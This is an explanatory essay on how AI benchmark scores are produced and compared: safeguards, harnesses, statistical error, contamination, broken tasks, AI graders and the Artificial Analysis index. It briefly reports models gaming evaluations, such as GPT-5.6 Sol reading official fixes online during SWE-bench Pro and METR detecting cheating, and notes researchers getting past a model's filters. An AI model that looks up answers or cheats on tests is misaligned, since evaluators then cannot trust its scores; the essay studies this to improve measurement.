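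Some published scores come from settings that customers cannot buy. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement included scores for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the page to show that Sol's result on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5% within hours. OpenAI later said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level unavailable to Sol's customers and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. The mistake made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

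The same announcement included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Each score may therefore come from whichever effort setting did best on that test. Someone who uses a single setting might not reach all of the published scores, even with the same model.

API limits can also prevent customers from reproducing a published score. Anthropic notes that customers can't reproduce Mythos 5's score of 79.4% on the longest version of GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long texts, because the problems exceed the API's limit of a million tokens. They also can't reproduce its score of 59% on Humanity's Last Exam, taken without tools, because some questions take longer than the hour that the API allows.

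Sometimes the tested system is an agent that can call the model more than once. Google DeepMind (2026) reported a CyberGym result for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its small model for finding software flaws, using an agent that could call the model up to five times before writing one report. The result is a fair test of the agent, but it would be a poor guide for a customer who planned to call the model once.

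### Changes after launch

A model's score can become out of date when its developer changes the safeguards, even if the weights stay the same. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic replaced its safeguard against building rival frontier models with one that falls back to an Opus model, and revised the system card to match. A bigger change came on 1 July, when the model returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. This classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, so Fable 5's June score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench may be too high for the version people used in July.

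The fallback can also change, because Anthropic's rule for its apps is to use "the most recent" Opus model. Each new Opus release would therefore improve Fable 5's answers to blocked questions without any change to Fable 5.

Developers also update models without changing their names. OpenAI notes in its safety results for GPT-5.5 Instant that the figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Prices also change. Carbon's API price doubled on 1 December, according to Keverenge, so any November estimate of its cost per task is now half the current cost.

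Published scores sometimes change while the product stays the same. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% and, within about a day, back to 4.2%. The score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance.

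Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by such late changes, since the test set-up is often still shifting in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and keep the better result, and that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Several changes favoured Astra, but others raised the scores of Anthropic's models on a healthcare test, so the evidence for deliberate manipulation is weak. A stronger criticism is that readers had to compare archived pages to find out that anything had changed.

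### Which version should testers use?

Which version to test depends on what the score is for. Someone judging how dangerous a model could be should test it without safeguards, because safeguards can fail, as they did when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters, and someone who steals the weights doesn't get the filters with them. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities in biology, for example by theft. Testing only Fable 5 would have made the model look about as capable of hacking as Opus 4.8, which is true only while the filters work. OpenAI similarly says it runs its safety tests without system-level safeguards to check "the model's underlying behavior".

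Scores from a model tested without filters also stay valid until its weights change, whereas a test of the product needs repeating whenever the developer adjusts a filter.

Buyers need a score that reflects the product's refusals, fallbacks and limits. The unfiltered model's score is a good substitute only if their work never triggers the filters, and ProgramBench suggests that they may not know this in advance. Product tests also matter for safety because they show what the general public can ordinarily do with the model.

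A score from either kind of test becomes misleading when a developer publishes it for one audience and leaves it in place for another. Carbon's results without safeguards may have suited the cyber defenders who received the model in October, if Google gave them a version with fewer restrictions. After 10 November, most readers were ordinary customers, but the figures were the same. The best remedy is to publish both scores, as Anthropic did for four of the tests in the table above. Publishing both for Firefox and ExploitBench as well would have been better still, even if the results had only confirmed that Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8.

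### What a score label should state

A label needs to give enough detail for someone else to test the same system, or to see that they can't. It should include the model's version, the date of the test, the safeguards in force and how often they intervened, the reasoning effort and its cost per task, the harness, the number of attempts, and who ran the test. The harness alone can make a large difference. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. If no customer can buy the tested set-up, the label should state that too. Chen would also require a company that changes a published score to report what changed in the test.

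For Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, most of this fits in one line: "Claude Fable 5, final snapshot, June 2026, production safeguards on, 20.9% of trials handed to Claude Opus 4.8, high effort, mini-SWE-agent harness, run by Anthropic: 84.3%". All of these details are in the system card, but a reader who looks only at its summary table would miss several. For instance, the table's caption gives max effort as the standard for Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench at high effort.

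In its June rankings, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)" at 60 points and $3.25 per task, ahead of "Claude Opus 4.8 (max)" at 56 points and $1.78. The Fable 5 label leaves out the effort level but shows that a second model produced some of the answers. Artificial Analysis noted that Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, which made Opus 4.8 the highest-scoring model that people could use.

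## When are two scores on the same benchmark comparable?

Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable when both models took the same version of the test under the same conditions, and the gap between them is too large to be chance. Published comparisons often don't meet this standard. Changing only the software around a model has moved its score by 44 points, and on a test of 100 tasks even a six-point lead can easily be chance.

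### From a task to a percentage

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the whole procedure for running a model on FrontierMath. The harness sends the model a problem with about a page of instructions. The model can reason in writing and run Python code, with up to 30 seconds for each piece of code. Everything it reads and writes counts towards a limit of one million tokens, and at 660,000 the harness makes it submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short Python function that returns a number or formula. The score is the share of problems the model gets right, with missing answers counted as wrong.

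Another tester could use the same problems with a lower token limit or different instructions and publish the result under the same benchmark's name.

Prompt wording now has little effect on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular testing programs, which word GPQA Diamond's questions differently and use different default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but reruns with the same prompt and temperature varied about as much.

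The harness matters more on agent tasks, where it also controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 39 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The model scored 94.9% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness, and 51.3% with a research harness called CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent worked better for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 100% with it and lower with the two other harnesses tested. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

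Most such figures come from one run of each combination, so luck may explain part of the gap. Liu and Han (2026) checked this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did an unchanged rerun. On a larger set of tasks, most differences between harnesses were under 5 points. But one harness, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that hit the output limit, and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model. Readers therefore can't correct for a harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

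Reasoning effort is just as hard to correct for. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared low and high effort on 200 questions. With high effort, the score of OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74%, while that of Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8%. Each developer also defines its own effort levels, so two models at "high" may use very different amounts of computation. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. With single runs, that difference could well be chance.

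The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Raising them further let the model succeed with wasteful methods, such as installing a large software library for a small calculation. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent tests unless the testers document and match their set-ups.

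Testers also have to decide whether to count errors as failures. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the testing system crashes on five others, its score is 60% with the crashes as failures and 63.2% without them. Liu and Han drop tasks lost to such faults. Epoch AI counted them as failures when it compared companies that host open-weight models, though it normally clears up errors before publishing a score. Some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short, and one ignored the effort setting, so low, medium and high gave the same result. But it makes sense to score a model's refusals and answers that exceed its own token limit as failures, because customers would run into them as well.

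### How big a lead has to be

Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 66. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool, since people want to know how good the models are at that kind of task and not just at those 100. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample to another. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, each marked right or wrong, it is

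√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

That gives a standard error of 4.9 points for A and 4.7 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.7²), or about 6.8 points, which is more than B's six-point lead. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 7 points in A's favour to 19 in B's. Two equally good models would differ by six points or more in over a third of such comparisons. For a six-point lead to pass the usual 95% threshold, the test would need about 500 tasks.

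This calculation treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. Comparing them task by task is more precise, because models tend to find the same tasks hard. Suppose the 100 results looked like this:

| | B solves the task | B fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 55 | 5 |
| A fails the task | 11 | 29 |

A and B had the same result on 84 of the 100 tasks, so only the other 16 are evidence of which is better. The standard error of the difference is now √((0.16 − 0.06²)/100), or 4.0 points, and the interval narrows to between 2 points in A's favour and 14 in B's, so B's lead could still be luck. If B had solved everything A solved and six more tasks, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. This calculation requires the results for each task, but launch announcements usually give only the totals.

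Averaging several runs of each task also makes a score more reliable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that the scores of two runs of the same system could differ by 2.2 to 6 points. Averaging reduces this noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In an example by Miller, with task difficulty spread evenly, four runs per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and even unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of it.

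Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how far both methods together can lower the lead needed for statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. For two models that each solve about half of the tasks, the lead must be about 11 points if their scores are treated separately, 8 points with task-by-task comparison, and between 2 and 4 points with repeated runs as well.

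The simple formula underestimates the standard error when tasks come in related groups. The mathematics test MGSM has the same questions in many languages, so a model that fails a question in French will probably fail it in German. Miller found that allowing for this grouping nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, according to which typical testing software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

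A test of 66 tasks can't reliably rank models with close scores, even when testers run it carefully. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8%, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. One task is worth 1.5 points, so the gap amounts to two tasks. The margins overlap, even though they cover only the variation between runs on these 66 tasks. The uncertainty about which model would do better on other tasks of this kind is larger. A single run at 64.8% has a standard error of 5.9 points, and repeated runs reduce only part of that. The test does separate models whose scores are far apart, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is clearly behind both at 37.3%.

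### Do developers' scores match independent ones?

Published scores on GPQA Diamond mostly match Epoch AI's own results. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best model it had also tested itself and compared the published score with its own. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
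| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed. For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error. All the results fell between -1 and 1, so none was beyond the ±1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

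This check is good evidence against large exaggeration on this benchmark, but weak evidence against small exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, it would miss a gap of less than about 4 to 6 points. It was also more lenient than necessary, because the standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, and both sides used the same 198 questions. Six of the eight published scores were slightly higher than Epoch's.

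The check also covered only one model per developer. Anthropic published a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed, but it couldn't identify the cause because testers often don't publish their prompts or temperatures.

The result doesn't show whether developers' scores on agent tasks are reliable, because a GPQA question needs one answer and no tools, so the harness has little effect on the score. By contrast, OpenAI reported in early 2025 that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath when told to use Python, but it scored 11% in Epoch's harness (*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*).

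Agent scores can agree more closely than that. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Fable 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.2%, each in its developer's own harness and no more than half a point below the developer's figure. Claude Opus 4.8, however, scored 78.9%, almost 4 points below Anthropic's figure. When both ran in the same harness, Terminus 2, Fable 5 scored 80.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Fable 5's lead is 0.6 or 2.5 points depending on the harness, and it may not lead at all, because each score has a margin of error of over 2 points.

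### Answers that leak

Contamination makes scores hard to compare because one model may have been trained on more of the answers than another. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its tasks are old bugs from public software projects, with publicly available fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task and check what they had memorized. All three reproduced some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

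Memorization can let a model pass tests that it couldn't pass by skill alone. For example, some tests in SWE-bench Verified require a particular name that the task description never mentions. On one such test, GPT-5.2 included the name in its written reasoning because it had memorized when the project introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. On SWE-bench Pro, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the second-highest effort level. When they removed the history and blocked most of the internet, its score at the second-highest level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning therefore probably came from more searching. METR, a research group that tests AI on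 long tasks, has also detected cheating in its own tests.

Blocking the internet keeps a model from looking up answers, but the model may already have learned them in training. Private test sets reduce both problems. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and normally reports scores on the rest. But unless a model has open weights, the tester has to send even private questions to the developer's servers. FrontierMath also has a conflict of interest. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so rivals can't prepare for the test on equal terms.

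### Faulty tasks and the real maximum

A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its answers are wrong. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, contain errors. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the highest score a model can legitimately get at around 93%. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so a difference between two of their scores could be noise.

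Newer benchmarks can have a much higher share of broken tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated those under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks, while the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

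Models can score above 70% even if 30% of tasks are broken, and the best had already reached 80.3%. Some faulty tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Others reject correct solutions, for instance because they require a detail that the instructions leave out, but a model can still pass them by guessing or remembering that detail. The maximum possible score is therefore uncertain, and two models with equal scores may have earned them on different mixtures of fair and faulty tasks.

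This also limits attempts to correct old scores. Epoch AI estimates that 43% of the original problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers had errors, so it rescales old scores by dividing them by 57%. An old score of 40% becomes about 70%. This is reasonable if models almost never earn points on faulty problems, for example because the official answer is wrong. On SWE-bench Pro, the same correction would give the best models scores above 100%.

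Benchmark makers often find faults in their tasks late. An early second review of a random sample of FrontierMath problems found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, a review with AI help flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. One reason for the delay is that weak models fail hard tasks anyway, so nobody notices when the answer key is wrong. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 faulty tasks and 20 with shortcuts in their benchmark only once agents were scoring near the top.

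*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks. That is 66%, far more than OpenAI's 30%, but 228 of the changes were mostly to the files that run the tests. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. The repaired test is more accurate, but the best models now score too close together to rank. It still separates weaker models, especially on its 51 hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of those and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, though the two tied on the other 591.

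Repairs to a benchmark also make old and new scores incomparable, even when its name hardly changes. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, revised about 20 and raised the time limit to eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 34.6% to 34.1% on version 3.0, but Fable 5 leads by 44.5% to 37.3% on 4.0. The models themselves may not have changed, although the effort settings may have differed. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to mark such repairs. When the first digit changes, testers must run the models again, but when only the second changes, they need only regrade the old answers.

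### When an AI marks the answers

Programs can grade multiple-choice answers or test code, but they can't easily check many other answers, such as written explanations, so testers often have another AI model grade those. SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, uses a model to decide whether each answer is correct. In tau-bench, which tests customer service agents, a second model plays the customer. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can change scores considerably.

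Grading errors can make close models look closer, even when the grader favors neither. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 61% (0.95 × 60 + 0.10 × 40), and one that is right 66% of the time scores 66.1%, so a true gap of 6 points shrinks to 5.1.

A biased grader can distort the comparison more. Models from the same developer often share training data and style, and a grader may be more likely to accept answers that resemble its own. If the grader above accepts 20% of wrong answers from a related model, the weaker model's score rises to 65%, which nearly closes the gap. Adding more tasks wouldn't help, because the error favours the same model every time.

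The grader is often one of the models being graded. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the behaviour of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 itself. They were counting actions such as checking a result, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging quality. When the grader judges quality, testers can hide which model wrote each answer, though the grader may still recognise the style. A better check is to grade the same answers again with a model from another developer and have people mark a sample. If the ranking changes with the grader, the scores don't establish which model is better.

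## What does a weighted average of benchmarks show?

A weighted average of benchmarks shows how well a model does on one mix of tests, run by one tester under the same conditions. It separates strong models from much weaker ones and lets buyers compare costs. It doesn't show which of two close models is better, because other weights might reverse their order. It also stops tracking progress once the tester changes the mix. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in August 2026, while its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 in October, although it is very probably the better model.

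### What goes into the Intelligence Index

In November 2026 the index reached version 5.0.1, which combines nine benchmarks in four categories. Each category has a quarter of the total weight.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Write reports, spreadsheets and slides from large sets of business files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
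| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office work across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 66 | 3 | 10% |
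| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research work by typing commands | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, or admit not knowing them | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

A model's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so a score of 60% on it adds 6 points. Some tests have strict scoring rules. On GDP.pdf, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for the task. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for a task, but gives none if the model breaks one of the task's restrictions.

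Artificial Analysis gives every model clear instructions but no worked examples. It sets the temperature to 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Reasoning models can write as much as their developers allow. If a request fails, the software retries it up to 30 times, and if it still fails, a person reviews the question. Both Terminal-Bench tests run in the mini-swe-agent harness, while AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode run in Stirrup, the company's own harness. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* listed a patched version of the index, 5.0.2, which also has nine benchmarks.

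### How a rating becomes points

AA-Briefcase has no natural percentage score, so Artificial Analysis gives each model an Elo rating, a number based on wins and losses against other models. AI judges mark each piece of work against a checklist. They also compare it with another model's work on the same task and choose which has the better analysis and which has the better presentation. Artificial Analysis combines these results into the rating and fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000.

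The rating then enters the index through this formula:

points = 15 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

The fraction can't go below 0 or above 1. A rating of 1000 adds 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points, and a rating of 1400 adds 6.75. When version 5.0 came out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating at 1812, which is worth 9.8 points. A model would need a rating of 2500 to earn all 15.

Elo ratings are relative, so adding a new model and recalculating can change an older model's rating even though its work is the same. To keep totals from drifting, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model. Ratings on the public AA-Briefcase leaderboard, where Sonnet 5.5 had 1811 in early December, keep changing. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language model designs, warns that category scores calculated from these live ratings may not average to the official total. The drift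 can be tiny, because one Elo point changes the index by less than a hundredth of a point.

### How other weights could change the order

When version 5.0 came out on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, both at max effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) also published their scores on individual tests, including these three:

| Benchmark | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus 5.5's lead |
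|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 42% | +0.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 63% | −0.6 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 64% | +0.4 points |

If the index replaced FrontierCode with Terminal-Bench-Science at the same weight, Opus 5.5 would gain 0.15 × (59 − 46), or 1.95 points, and reach about 60.0. Astra would gain 0.15 × (63 − 42), or 3.15 points, and take the lead with about 60.2.

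The published totals are rounded, so Opus 5.5's real lead could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. If it were exactly one point, a tie would require moving 12.5 percentage points of weight between these two tests, which is a large change. If the lead were smaller, a much smaller change might be enough.

A model's total also depends on which tasks the tests include. FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench tests and CritPt make up half of the index's weight but have only 308 tasks between them. Applying the standard error formula for a share of tasks solved to each test except AA-Briefcase, then combining the results by weight, gives an uncertainty of up to about 1.5 points in one model's total. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the uncertainty, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is better overall.

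A test's effect on the ranking depends on how far apart the models' scores are, as well as on its weight. In September, Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. Avoiding hallucinations had a weight of only 5%, but this gap added about 2 points to Astra's lead. Terminal-Bench 4.0 added another 1.9 points. AA-Briefcase had a weight of 15% but added about 0.7 points, because the models' ratings were only about 90 Elo points apart.

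### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Artificial Analysis replaces tests when they saturate. In January 2026, version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index removed three tests, including AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems on which GPT-5.2 had scored almost 97%. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, harder tests of document writing, factual recall and physics replaced them. The top score on the previous version had been 73. The models had not changed, but VentureBeat reported that the best ones scored 50 or below on the harder version.

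The index changed several more times during 2026. These are the published scores of five models, all at max effort:

| Model | v4.1 (July) | v4.1.1 (August and September) | v4.3 (September) | v5.0 (October and November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 61 | 47 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 66 | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | 58 |

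Subtracting a fixed number doesn't reliably convert scores from one version to another. Three models fell by 12 to 14 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, but between versions 4.3 and 5.0, Claude Fable 5.1 fell 4 points and Astra, which had been tied with it, rose 4. A model's best effort setting can also change between versions. Fable 5.1 did best at max effort on version 4.1.1, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives it 50 points at xhigh and 49 at max on version 5.0.

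Opus 5.5 is very likely an improvement on Opus 5, despite its lower score. Fable 5.1 scored 2 or 3 points higher than Opus 5 on both older versions, and Opus 5.5 scored 9 points higher than Fable 5.1 on version 5.0.

Even a small patch can change models' scores. Version 4.1.1 kept the same list of tests but replaced the AI models that grade three of them and updated a fourth test. Artificial Analysis (2026) said that most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Opus 5's published score rose from 61 to 63, although rounding may exaggerate that change.

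Older models often don't get a score on the new version, which makes comparisons over long periods impossible. When Raschka collected scores on 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a version 5.0 total. Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of AI progress that month for the same reason. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index that uses a fitted scale to compare models over time.

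### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis also reports what each model costs to run. When it introduced this measure in June, it divided a model's total bill by the number of tasks. It later switched to averaging the cost per task on each benchmark, using the benchmarks' index weights. Without the weights, short questions would dominate the result, because AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond contain 4,000 of the 5,156 tasks in version 5.0.1. Together they have only a quarter of the index weight.

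For many buyers, cost is more useful than a small difference in scores. On version 5.0, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at max effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, 3 points lower, and cost $1.27 per task. Running Opus 5.5 at lower effort doesn't necessarily give better value. At low effort, it cost $0.98 per task but scored 35.

Costs can't be compared across versions either. At max effort, Fable 5.1 cost Artificial Analysis (2026) $3.76 per task on version 4.1.1, $7.63 on version 4.3, and $13.04 on version 5.0. Anthropic hadn't raised its price per token, but the newer versions contained longer agent tasks.

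### Arguments for and against the index

The main argument for the index is that one tester runs every model with published methods. In their own announcements, developers often mix harnesses and effort settings, and they can choose which tests to feature. Six different models came first on at least one of the nine benchmarks in version 5.0, so developers could have truthfully advertised a first place for each of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but its index score was only 46, so someone who saw only the first result would overestimate the model as a whole.

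The same example also shows a weakness of the index, because a company that mainly needs terminal work might be right to choose Kimi. An average hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In Raschka's snapshot, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but it scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. For buyers, the score in the category closest to their own work is a more useful starting point than the total.

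The weights are a judgement about which abilities matter. Artificial Analysis says its tests reflect "real-world usage today", but its published method gives no calculation that leads to 25% for each category. In September, science had 20% and agent tasks had 30%. Scoring AA-Omniscience involves a similar judgement, with accuracy counting for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. The hallucination rate is calculated from the questions a model didn't get right, as the share it answered instead of declining. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would earn 5 points, the same as one that always guessed and was right half the time. A user who wants quick guesses and one who wants a model to admit ignorance would reasonably choose different weights.

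The index also consists mainly of English text. It includes some images, but Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model answers in Swahili. The company acknowledges that the index may not apply to every use, but calls it a more useful summary than "any other metric in existence today". That claim is hard to check because usefulness depends on the user.

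### Timing and business ties

The September changes to the index could look like a response to one model's score. Artificial Analysis published its first results for Astra on 3 September, version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September, according to the changelog in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. The company first reported that Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol "for similar performance" on the index, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Astra led Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 points on version 4.3, where it tied for first place.

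When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index, it said it had been planning version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. It brought some changes forward because the frontier was moving so quickly. It also doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make it harder for developers to train for the index. When it released version 4.3, it added that each change stood "on its own merits".

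These are good reasons for the changes, and a saturated test like GPQA Diamond had to be removed at some point. The timing is harder to defend. A tester that sees the results before deciding when to change the test may correct those that look wrong and leave alone those that look right, even without meaning to favour anyone. Announcing the dates of updates in advance would mostly avoid this.

Artificial Analysis also has business ties to companies whose models it ranks. It worked with Anthropic to test Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 before their release. IBM and Nvidia, which both develop models, are partners in its Cyber Index Alliance, a programme that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September to improve tests of cyber defence. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has invested in the company. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and the September changes ended Anthropic's sole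 lead days after the two companies worked together on Fable 5.1.

Outsiders can check only part of the index. Tests with private questions or answers account for 60% of the weight in version 5.0. Keeping this material private protects the tests from contamination but prevents others from repeating them. The other 40% comes from GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which anyone with API access and enough money can run.

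## How can models that took different tests be put on one scale?

Testers can put models that took different tests on one scale when enough other models have taken both tests, because those models' results show how much harder one test is than the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method to place 264 models on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Its values go back to 2023, so it can compare models over periods that the changing versions of the Intelligence Index can't cover. It is less useful for ranking the top few models, because the gaps between them are smaller than the uncertainty in each value.

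### From school exams to benchmarks

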